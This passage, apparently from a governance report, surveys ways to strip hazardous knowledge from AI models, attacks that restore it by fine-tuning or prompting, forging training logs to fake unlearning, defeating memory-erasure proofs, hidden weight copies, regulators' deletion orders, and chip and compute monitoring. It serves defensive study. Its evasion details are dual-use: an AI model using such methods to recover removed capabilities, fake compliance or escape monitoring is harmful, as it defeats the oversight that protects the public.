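Filtering tokens also made the knowledge harder to restore. At the largest model size, undoing strict token filtering took about 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU. But undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. For every method, the text needed became a smaller share of the pretraining data as the models grew.

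Filtering depends on an accurate classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but then the model loses more harmless knowledge.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous subject but confines that knowledge to weights the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering* because filters make so many mistakes. They point out that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents with 44% precision, so 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless.

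One method reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier confidently assigns to that subject changes only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text that is clearly about something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Text the classifier is unsure about can change any weight. In practice, if that text is about the unwanted subject, it mostly changes the reserved weights, which already handle that material best. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which also removes much of what the model learned from text the classifier missed.

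Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. But it also took 92 million tokens when a strict document filter was used instead, and 85 million with a weaker one. For a given loss of biology, the method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did, although reaching the same general ability took about 6% more compute.

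*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers trained a model with 800 million weights that had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can leave out any of these modules when running the model. A hospital's virologists could use a version with the virology module while the public used one without it. Offering five versions by filtering would require training five models. In models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, but the relearning test used only about half a million tokens of text. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text to recover some of the knowledge.

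These methods have to be in place when training begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to apply the same idea to a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the router picks eight out of 256.

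The REX method adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts, which the developer deletes before publishing the model.

Deleting the experts reduced Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, so much of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the model. A round of RMU then lowered the score to 32.4%. Its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly on biology and health questions.

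Jin and colleagues report that after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model's biology score was only 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone had recovered to 78.3%. But for this test they fine-tuned the complete model and then deleted the new experts, which removed much of the biology knowledge that had returned during fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the published model doesn't have those experts. When the researchers fine-tuned the stripped model, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, regaining about three-fifths of what it had lost. They had also removed life-science material from the fine-tuning text. An attacker would use hazardous text and would presumably recover more.

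### Training against the subject

Filtering leaves the model ignorant but does nothing else to make the subject hard to learn. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried adding suppression during training. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the training tokens, and used the most medical quarter of what they had removed as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on these examples. In simplified form:

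ordinary step: weights − η × slope of the penalty on kept text

suppression step: weights + *c* × η × slope of the penalty on medical text

Here η is the learning rate, the slope is the rate at which the penalty changes as each weight increases, and *c* sets how strong the suppression is (3 for the largest model and 5 for the others). Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but in this method the ordinary steps keep repairing the damage.

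The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took. The last column compares DETER's count with the length of the original training run, which was about 20 tokens per weight.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering alone | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER | DETER, as a share of pretraining |
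|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

At the largest model size, an attacker needs about 20 times as much text to undo DETER as to undo filtering alone, and about 14 times as much as when RMU follows filtering. General ability fell only slightly. But undoing DETER still takes only 2.09 million tokens, which is about 1.5 million words, or perhaps fifteen long books. By the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token, one advanced chip could train on that much text in about a minute. The original training run used roughly 20 billion tokens, about ten thousand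 times as many.

Glarou and Jaggi emphasise that DETER's advantage over filtering grows with model size. That is true of the token counts, but the last column shows no clear rise. As a share of pretraining, the amount of text an attacker needs stays roughly constant with DETER but falls with filtering alone, from about 0.006% at the smallest model size to 0.0005% at the largest. If DETER's share stayed near 0.01% for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need a billion tokens of relevant text. The hazardous-biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attack contain only about 150 million. That extrapolation is unreliable, because the models were small and the experiments used medical knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

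Document filtering resisted an attack of 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but failed after 0.10 million here. The models, subjects and filters were different, but differences in the tests probably explain much of the gap. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text. A model can get better at that partly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that let the attacker succeed fastest. On medical exam questions, DETER still did better than document filtering at the end of a longer attack, but its lead over token filtering had disappeared.

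### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

A model can use information it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. A user can paste in a document like this, and a model with a search tool can find one itself.

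O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues for the point that a model doesn't need to know harmful information in order to provide it. This supports an argument against relying on unlearning or filtering at all to control content. Gaps in a model's knowledge offer less protection as the model gets better at understanding unfamiliar material, and developers are trying to improve that ability.

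O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This argument seems right for simple facts but weaker for difficult papers, where the user may need the model to explain a method or combine several sources. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the summaries, and it worked well when combined with filtering. But none of the defences the team tested, alone or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the summary in the prompt.

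For a hosted model, the same weakness gives the developer something to monitor. If the model lacks knowledge of the subject, the user has to supply the documents or the model has to search for them, and either will appear in the logs. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to work through a dangerous problem at length, which gives classifiers more text to examine. A developer could also offer trusted users a database of the missing material. None of this helps with a published model, because nobody but the user sees the prompts.

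### Does a higher cost matter?

An attacker who has the data can always train the knowledge into the model, so the case for filtering depends on how hard the data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data could become the main obstacle. WMDP was expensive to build even though it covers only relatively harmless material. Building a collection that taught real weapons work would require experts who know which papers matter and which are wrong. Nobody has measured how good such a collection has to be for fine-tuning on it to work.

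That is a reasonable argument for filtering as a defence against people untrained in the field, who might otherwise get step-by-step help from a downloaded model. Filtering won't stop a state laboratory, which already has the papers and the experts. In the condition *D* + *R* < *C*, filtering lengthens the conversion time *C* by the time it takes to assemble the data, very little of which is computing. Outsiders might notice someone recruiting virologists to build a dataset, but not a fine-tuning run on a private machine.

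Filtering works best against dangers that depend on specific facts found in a small share of documents. It doesn't reliably make models less toxic or less willing to help with harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Skills built from general reasoning may be even harder to filter out. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text about a subject, while some of the text that teaches a skill may not mention the subject. A model that understands programs well enough to repair them already has much of what it needs to break into them, and a developer can't remove programming from the training data without ruining the product. REX reduced Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions almost to chance, but those questions test knowledge of hacking rather than the ability to do it.

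Filtering training data does not affect the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded, so one developer's filter achieves little while an equally capable unfiltered model is available.

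## Proving that a model and its copies have been deleted

Suppose a government orders a developer to get rid of a dangerous model, and the developer reports that it has done so. If the developer altered the model, an inspector has to check whether the new version still holds the dangerous knowledge. If it deleted the file, the inspector has to check whether the file is gone from the machine. In either case, someone may have kept another copy of the original. Researchers have proposed proofs of unlearning and proofs of erasure, but a proof that no other copy exists would have to cover every machine that might hold one.

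### Proving that a model has unlearned something

Like unlearning itself, these proofs grew out of privacy law. When someone asks a company to remove their data, the company has a motive to pretend to comply, because retraining is expensive and may make the model worse. The person who asked can't tell whether the company removed it.

A developer could try to prove unlearning by handing over a training log in which the deleted data never appear. The log records the model's weights at successive points in training, called checkpoints, along with the batch of examples and the settings used at each step. A verifier can load one checkpoint, repeat the training on the recorded batch and compare the result with the next checkpoint. However, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer can fake such a log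 without changing the model.

The trick works because training averages over each batch, and different batches can have the same average. Take a model with a single weight *w* that learns to predict a number. For an example *x*, the slope of the penalty is *w* − *x*, and each step changes the weight as follows:

new weight = *w* − 0.5 × average of (*w* − *x*) over the batch.

If the weight is 10 and the batch contains 2 and 6, the slopes are 8 and 4. Their average is 6, so the new weight is 7. Someone then asks the developer to delete the 6. The developer changes the batch in the log to 3 and 5. Their slopes are 7 and 5, which also average 6. A verifier who repeats the step therefore still gets 7, even though the developer has kept the weight that the 6 helped produce.

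Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A real model has far too many weights for a perfect match to be likely, so they sampled other batches at random and kept the closest. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 examples, the forged steps missed the recorded weights by a distance of only about a millionth. Bigger batches made forging easier, because the averages of large samples differ less. If the examples are independent, the chance that a batch's update lies further than ε from the long-run average is at most

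σ² / (*b* × ε²),

where *b* is the batch size and σ² measures how much the updates from single examples vary. A batch ten times as large makes this limit ten times smaller.

The developer also has the genuine log, so it needs to replace only the batches that contained the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the log can prove unlearning. A developer can at most prove that it ran a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can scrutinise how it did so. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that a dishonest provider could get past both main kinds of check while keeping the information.

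### Can a verifier spot a forgery?

Later work suggests that forgeries are easier to detect than this implies. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) notes that repeating even a genuine training step rarely gives exactly the same result, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. A verifier has to tolerate errors of that size, but a forgery passes only if its error is no larger.

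In tests on four small models, when the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise format. When the forger had to replace only one example in 100, the error in bfloat16 was sometimes no larger than an honest one. But that error varied a lot during training, and a forger has to replace the example every time it appears.

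The verifier still has to choose how much error to tolerate. In one of the tests, repeating a step on the same type of chip gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, while an honest log from a different chip could be off by 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would therefore lead the verifier to accuse an honest developer, but a much looser one may let a forgery through. The error fell to zero with the original type of chip, the original software and the right settings, which is a good reason for inspectors to insist on using the developer's own hardware. The largest model in these tests had 5.7 million weights, and the same margins may not hold for one with a trillion.

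*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a way to replay the training of much larger language models exactly, without the deleted data, which would remove the need for a tolerance. The system records a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The paper acknowledges that this does not protect against an operator who controls both the file and its hash. The operator would have to send the hashes to an outside body during training.

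There is also a theoretical argument that forgeries should stand out. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacement data are. Under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of data points that would pass shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((*d* − *r*)/2),

where ε is the verifier's tolerance, *d* is how many numbers describe a data point, and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* is 12 and *r* is 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes forging points 100,000 times rarer. A forger would search for them instead of drawing at random, but Dixit and colleagues expect that whatever it found would look odd enough for statistical tests to pick out.

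Forging a training history is most plausible when the developer has to hide only one person's data, because a single example hardly affects the average of a large batch. A whole subject such as virology would appear in many batches, so faking its absence should be much harder. An inspector who is worried about weapons and has access to the weights can also run a relearning test, which is a more direct check than the training history. This test can expose a false claim of unlearning but can't prove a true one.

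Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the log with stronger evidence. Such a proof convinces a verifier that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the data or the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to unlearning and adds defences against two published forging methods. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), the developer also commits to the unlearned weights by issuing a code that matches only those weights, and later predictions have to refer to that code. Customers can then check that the official service runs the approved model.

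*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) warns about the size of these proofs and the delays they cause with large models. It also says that secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that can certify what they run, mostly have too little memory to hold such a model. Even a small, fast proof would not show that the original weights had been deleted. ZK-APEX acknowledges that an archived copy may remain on the device and leaves its deletion to other methods.

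### Proving that a machine has been erased

A deleted file is often recoverable, and a suspicious inspector has little reason to trust the owner's word that it is gone. In a proof of secure erasure, the inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then checks that the device is holding all of it. If it is, the memory has no room left for the file.

Suppose a device has 100 kilobytes of memory and the owner wants to keep a 10-kilobyte file. The inspector sends 100 kilobytes of random data, and the device must return a code calculated from all of it, using the last few bytes as the key. Because the key comes last, the device has to store the data before it can calculate the code, and random data can't be compressed. If the owner's file is still there, the device has room for only 90 kilobytes and would have to guess the other 80,000 bits, which is practically impossible.

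This 2010 design requires sending as much data as the device can store. Some later versions send only a short random number, from which the device calculates a table that fills its memory. The inspector then asks for entries from the table. A device that has kept only part of it has to recalculate the missing entries, so it answers late. But in one of these versions, doubling the memory makes building the table take about four times as long, and another provably erases only one thirty-second of the memory.

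All of this assumes that the inspector knows how much memory the device has and that the device works alone. An owner who has secretly added another 10 kilobytes can keep the file and pass every challenge. If the device can get another machine to produce the proof, older protocols are "trivially defeated", according to Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*.

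Their solution relies partly on timing. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply can't have come from far away. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) used the same idea to rule out help from distant machines. In a data centre, though, the helping machine could be in the next rack. To rule out one three metres away, an inspector would have to detect a delay of about 20 billionths of a second.

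The technique was designed to remove malicious software from cheap connected devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory. The protocols worked, though slow devices could take several seconds. In one example that allows for outside helpers, the guarantee covered 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory after 71 timed exchanges. If the same percentage applied to 2 terabytes of storage, the remaining 200 gigabytes could hold a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each.

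Large storage is a problem for the simple version too, because sending enough random data to fill 100 terabytes would take more than nine days at 125 megabytes a second. Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which has to withstand forensic recovery by someone with physical access to the device. An inspector with access to the building would probably do better to remove the drives and watch someone shred them. The inspector would still need a trustworthy hash of the model, recorded earlier, to know that the drives had held the right file.

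### The copy that nobody declared

An inspector could check every declared machine correctly and still miss a copy on a drive in someone's desk drawer. Nuclear inspectors face the same completeness problem with undeclared plants, but they have physical evidence to help them. Inspectors could estimate the output of South Africa's enrichment plant from the waste it left, but copying a file leaves nothing comparable to measure.

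The copies are also easy to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about 1 terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers regularly save the weights during training in case a machine fails, and backup systems copy those saves. Each save from late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Even a developer trying in good faith to delete every copy could easily miss one.

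Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it may be infeasible for one state to convince others that it has deleted every copy of a model, even when it has. He concludes that governments should prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being trained. His standard of proof is demanding because he has in mind rival states that each fear the other is cheating, and he accepts that some governments may settle for less assurance. But the difficulty remains under a lower standard, because inspectors can only search the places they know about.

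Access logs can still provide evidence against a hidden copy. They may show who opened the weights and how much data left the building. If only six people ever had access and no more than a few gigabytes ever left the network, there are few ways a copy could have got out. The logs are much less useful if they began after the model was trained, or if the suspected party kept them.

Special chips might make the records harder to rewrite. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes chips that sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model, and reports that a limited version already exists. But the certificates don't cover chips the owner never declared. Inspectors could also check whether security was good enough to make a leak unlikely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that this will be harder to show for weights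 than for chips, because weights need much stronger security.

People who know about a hidden copy might report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Silence is stronger evidence that no copy exists when more people would know about one. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden copy. If enough people would know about it to make the chance of a report 50%, silence lowers the estimate to about 11%. If only two loyal officials would know, and the chance that either talks is 5%, silence lowers it only to about 19%.

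Watermarks and fingerprints can help identify a copy of a model once someone finds it. A developer can give each recipient a slightly different version of the weights and use the differences to trace a leaked file to whoever leaked it. The watermark on Mistral's leaked model could be used this way. A plain hash is less useful for identifying copies because changing a single weight changes the hash. An investigator can instead compare the weights, which usually stay close to the original after light fine-tuning. Neither watermarks nor fingerprints can find a copy that its holder keeps offline.

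### When regulators order a model deleted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has ordered companies to delete models since 2019, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Algorithmic Disgorgement* explains that this can mean destroying a whole model if the company can't remove the offending data.

The first case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The FTC told it to delete the data and any algorithms derived even partly from them. There was already reason to distrust the company's promises, because it had assured Facebook years earlier that the data were gone, and in 2018 newspapers reported that copies still existed.

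In January 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, as saying that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", whereas the agency had let earlier offenders keep their algorithms. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models. According to Mintz (2024), the company, by then called Paravision, said in a compliance report a year later that it had deleted them. That report is the company's own account, though the legal risks of making a false report to the FTC give a company some reason to be honest.

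The third order, in 2022, was against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over an app that had collected children's health data, partly without parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models built on them. In *Weight Watchers App*, a German report on the order, Diedrich mentions criticism that it was vague about what had to be deleted, and says it was unclear how the FTC could check that every such algorithm had been destroyed. No outside check seems to have been widely reported in any of the three cases.

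That may matter less for this sort of offence than it would for a weapon. The purpose was to stop companies profiting from data they shouldn't have had, and a company that secretly keeps a facial-recognition model can't make much money from it without selling it. Customers, rivals and former employees may then notice. But someone who wants a model to help with one attack can use a hidden copy once and never show it to anyone.

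The FTC may now be less inclined to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*) reported in March that Commissioner Mark Meador had described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

European law addresses the problem through its rules on personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Regulators can even order a developer to erase such a model. The rules don't apply to a model that counts as anonymous, which requires that the chance of extracting personal data from it be insignificant, given any means people are reasonably likely to use. Data Protection Report's *The EDPB Opinion on training AI models using personal data* (2025) doubts that large language models will generally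 pass this test. The test depends on what can be extracted from the model, so forging a training log wouldn't help a developer pass it.

The opinion also affects copies held by other companies. A business that deploys someone else's model has to make a suitable assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully, and can't ignore a court's or regulator's finding that the developer did. This may persuade law-abiding companies to stop using a model after such a finding, but only companies that regulators can find. Two days after the opinion, Italy's regulator announced a €15 million fine and corrective measures against OpenAI, which said it would appeal.

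More recent European cases have restricted what companies do without ordering them to delete a model. In late 2026 the Irish regulator asked X to stop training AI on data collected by its Grok Bot agent. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, citing Politico Europe, says that X confirmed it had complied and that the regulator was still trying to establish what had happened.

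A Dutch court had better evidence in March 2026, when it ordered xAI and X to stop their chatbot Grok from producing child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the companies categorically denied on 9 March that Grok could still generate such content. That same day Offlimits, the organisation that brought the case, used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from a single photograph. The judges found that this cast reasonable doubt on the companies' assurances. They set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that failed to comply and required xAI to explain in writing how it had complied.

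Offlimits could disprove the denial with one successful attempt because Grok was still online. If the court had ordered xAI to delete the model and xAI had said it was gone, Offlimits would have had nothing to test.

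## Monitoring the chips, services and materials a capability still needs

The strongest argument for monitoring is that inspectors can count the scarce things people need to use their knowledge, even if they never find the knowledge itself. Mahdi Obeidi buried centrifuge drawings in his garden, but Iraq would still have needed thousands of centrifuges to enrich uranium. Similarly, someone who hides a model on a drive needs a computer large enough to run it.

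For AI, the scarce input is usually the advanced chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), policymakers like to regulate computing power because large training runs use a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the amount of computation is easy to quantify. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step.

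### Finding the chips

A chip registry would work much like a nuclear ledger. Manufacturers would report each advanced chip and its buyer, owners would report any sale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the registry listed them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, says such inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in to count chips and set up cameras. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because few companies make the chips and newer training methods can link many small sites into one large one.

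A chip could also prove roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends it a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. As in the timed proofs of erasure, the delay limits the distance, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. But anyone who extracts the key can use it to sign replies from an approved building while the chip runs somewhere else.

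Neither method finds chips that were never on the register. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, intelligence agencies and police would look for these chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. They might find most of the chips. But companies have been selling powerful AI chips for years, so a register started now would lack a trusted total, just as the IAEA lacks one for Iran's centrifuges.

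### Checking what the chips are doing

The location of a chip doesn't reveal whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification that could distinguish the two. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six.

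Much of the hardware checking comes down to a subtraction, similar to the nuclear material balance:

unexplained computing = what the chips could have done − declared work that inspectors have verified − confirmed idle time.

A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million, the other 300,000, about 4%, are unexplained. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard of comparison, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 300,000 chip-hours are enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. Three such months would allow a secret training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft treaty bans training, so a 4% gap could hide a violation, as it could at a large reprocessing plant.

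Inspectors could verify declared work by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. If 1% of the parts were falsely declared, repeating 300 of them would expose at least one about 95% of the time. The inspectors would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A simpler method is to limit the chips' connections. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The outside link can carry text answers, which are tiny, but it is too slow for the updates that groups must exchange to train a model together. One set of updates is as large as the model's weights. For a trillion-weight model, sending the updates or stealing the weights would take 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. Compression would shorten that, and researchers are getting better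 at training over slow connections, so inspectors would have to keep reviewing the limit.

The methods are at very different stages. The table combines the assessments of Ansari and Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Chip-hours, network use and power for each customer | Companies already collect them for billing, but each sees only its own customers |
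| Workload classifiers | Whether a job looks like AI training | 95% accurate in cooperative tests; nobody has tested them systematically against evasion |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips, and why | Simple for one company, but customers can split work among several |
| Power meters | Large, steady electricity use | Usable now, but can't tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
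| Metering inside chips | How many operations each chip has done | Proposed; up to four years to develop and about four more to spread |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips matches the declared work | Proposed; could be fitted to existing chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Almost any violation that people know about | Nearly ready, but dependent on who talks |

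Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get round the hardware layers until research advances substantially, so for now an agreement would depend mostly on people. Even existing laws that set computing thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the European Union, the United States or Britain.

### Guarding every copy

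Some rules concern what people do with a particular model, such as using it to design weapons. Scher and Thiergart point out that enforcing these rules requires inspectors to know about and monitor every running copy. They think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few data centres, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing the weights. Inspectors could then log every request and check that the agreed safeguards were running.

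This arrangement fails if even one copy of the model exists outside the guarded data centres. A thief could run that copy while the data centres' logs stayed perfect, and inspectors would have little hope of finding it.

Scher and Thiergart also mention ways to make a stolen copy of a model useless. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, although today's chips may not keep the key safe. The developer could also keep one layer of the model in a central data centre that every user must go through. They call this second idea speculative, because it fails if someone can reproduce the missing layer. Neither idea helps with a model whose complete weights are already public.

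### A trillion weights on one server

A published model with a trillion weights can run on one standard server with eight H100 chips if the weights are compressed. Developers often store each weight in half a byte instead of two, which reduces the file from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. The server has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for the compressed model and some working space. The draft treaty's commentary put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so one server would have cost around $250,000. Renting one at $3 per chip-hour costs $24 an hour.

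The table compares this with training. It assumes the model uses 32 billion weights per token, as Moonshot's Kimi K2 does, and that fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added weights.

| Activity | Operations | H100 chips | Time | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model from scratch | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 90 days | About 41 megawatts |
| Fine-tuning the published model on 100 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 16 | About an hour | About 20 kilowatts |
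| Running the published model | Depends on use | 8 | As long as the user likes | About 10 kilowatts |

Training on this scale uses as much electricity as a sizeable town, so a monitor would have a good chance of noticing it. Running the model on a server takes about 10 kilowatts, as much as an electric oven and a home car charger together. For comparison, Ansari cites BLOOM, an open model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, fifteen times as much as the server.

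None of these proposals would catch the server, and they aren't meant to. Baker and colleagues consider only rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings.

Tightening that limit would achieve little, because a patient user may not need AI chips at all. The 32 billion weights needed for each token take up 16 gigabytes at half a byte each. A large ordinary server that reads 400 gigabytes a second from memory could therefore generate up to 25 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person asking questions about a virus, though too slow for a company serving many customers.

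Monitoring is more likely to catch someone who wants to run the model on a large scale. If one eight-chip server can handle 50 long tasks at once (50 is a guess, and the real number varies a lot with the task), an attacker who wants to run 10,000 AI agents at once needs 200 servers, with 1,600 chips and a power draw of about 2 megawatts. A cloud company or a chip registry might well notice that. Monitoring chips could therefore limit how many targets an attacker can pursue at once, even though it can't prevent an isolated misuse.

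### How thresholds age

Rules on AI training usually apply above a fixed number of operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If a capability now costs *c* operations, the threshold is *t*, and the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the capability drops below the threshold after

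log(*c*/*t*) / log(*g*) years.

A capability that needs 100 times the threshold compute would fall to the threshold in about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and 2.6 years if *g* is 6. The draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring above 10²². If *g* is 3, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below the ban's limit in 4.2 years and below the monitoring threshold in 8.4.

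This rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take about 4.4 years, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.8 years. Sixfold a year is slightly faster than the fastest rate in their range. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites newer evidence that several of the most important improvements help by different amounts at small and large scales. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore not apply to small ones.

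Regulators also have a reason to raise thresholds, even though doing so weakens monitoring. Developers have been doubling the computing used for leading models about every six months, so more models cross any fixed threshold. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, which would spare many developers the paperwork. But at the threefold rate, a tenfold increase would let each capability fall below the threshold about two years sooner. A developer can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning or distilling an existing model instead of training a new one.

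To keep thresholds from becoming outdated, the draft treaty restricts research on better algorithms as well as the use of chips. The research restrictions are much harder to verify. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them had taken fewer than eight H100s, or their equivalent, to develop. He calls that "small enough to be effectively undetectable", and it is less than half of what the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored.

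Scher therefore relies more on restricting researchers. He estimates that tens of thousands of them are relevant to leading AI development, and he expects that criminalizing the research would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he admits this is speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would stretch 4.2 years to 42. That is probably too hopeful, because the remaining researchers could choose the most promising ideas, and AI systems may soon do much of the work. Scher acknowledges that AI systems doing research would be easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

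### Where export controls still bite

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, September) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that everyone must pass through and only a few can control. Governments have tried to control AI at several chokepoints, with mixed results.

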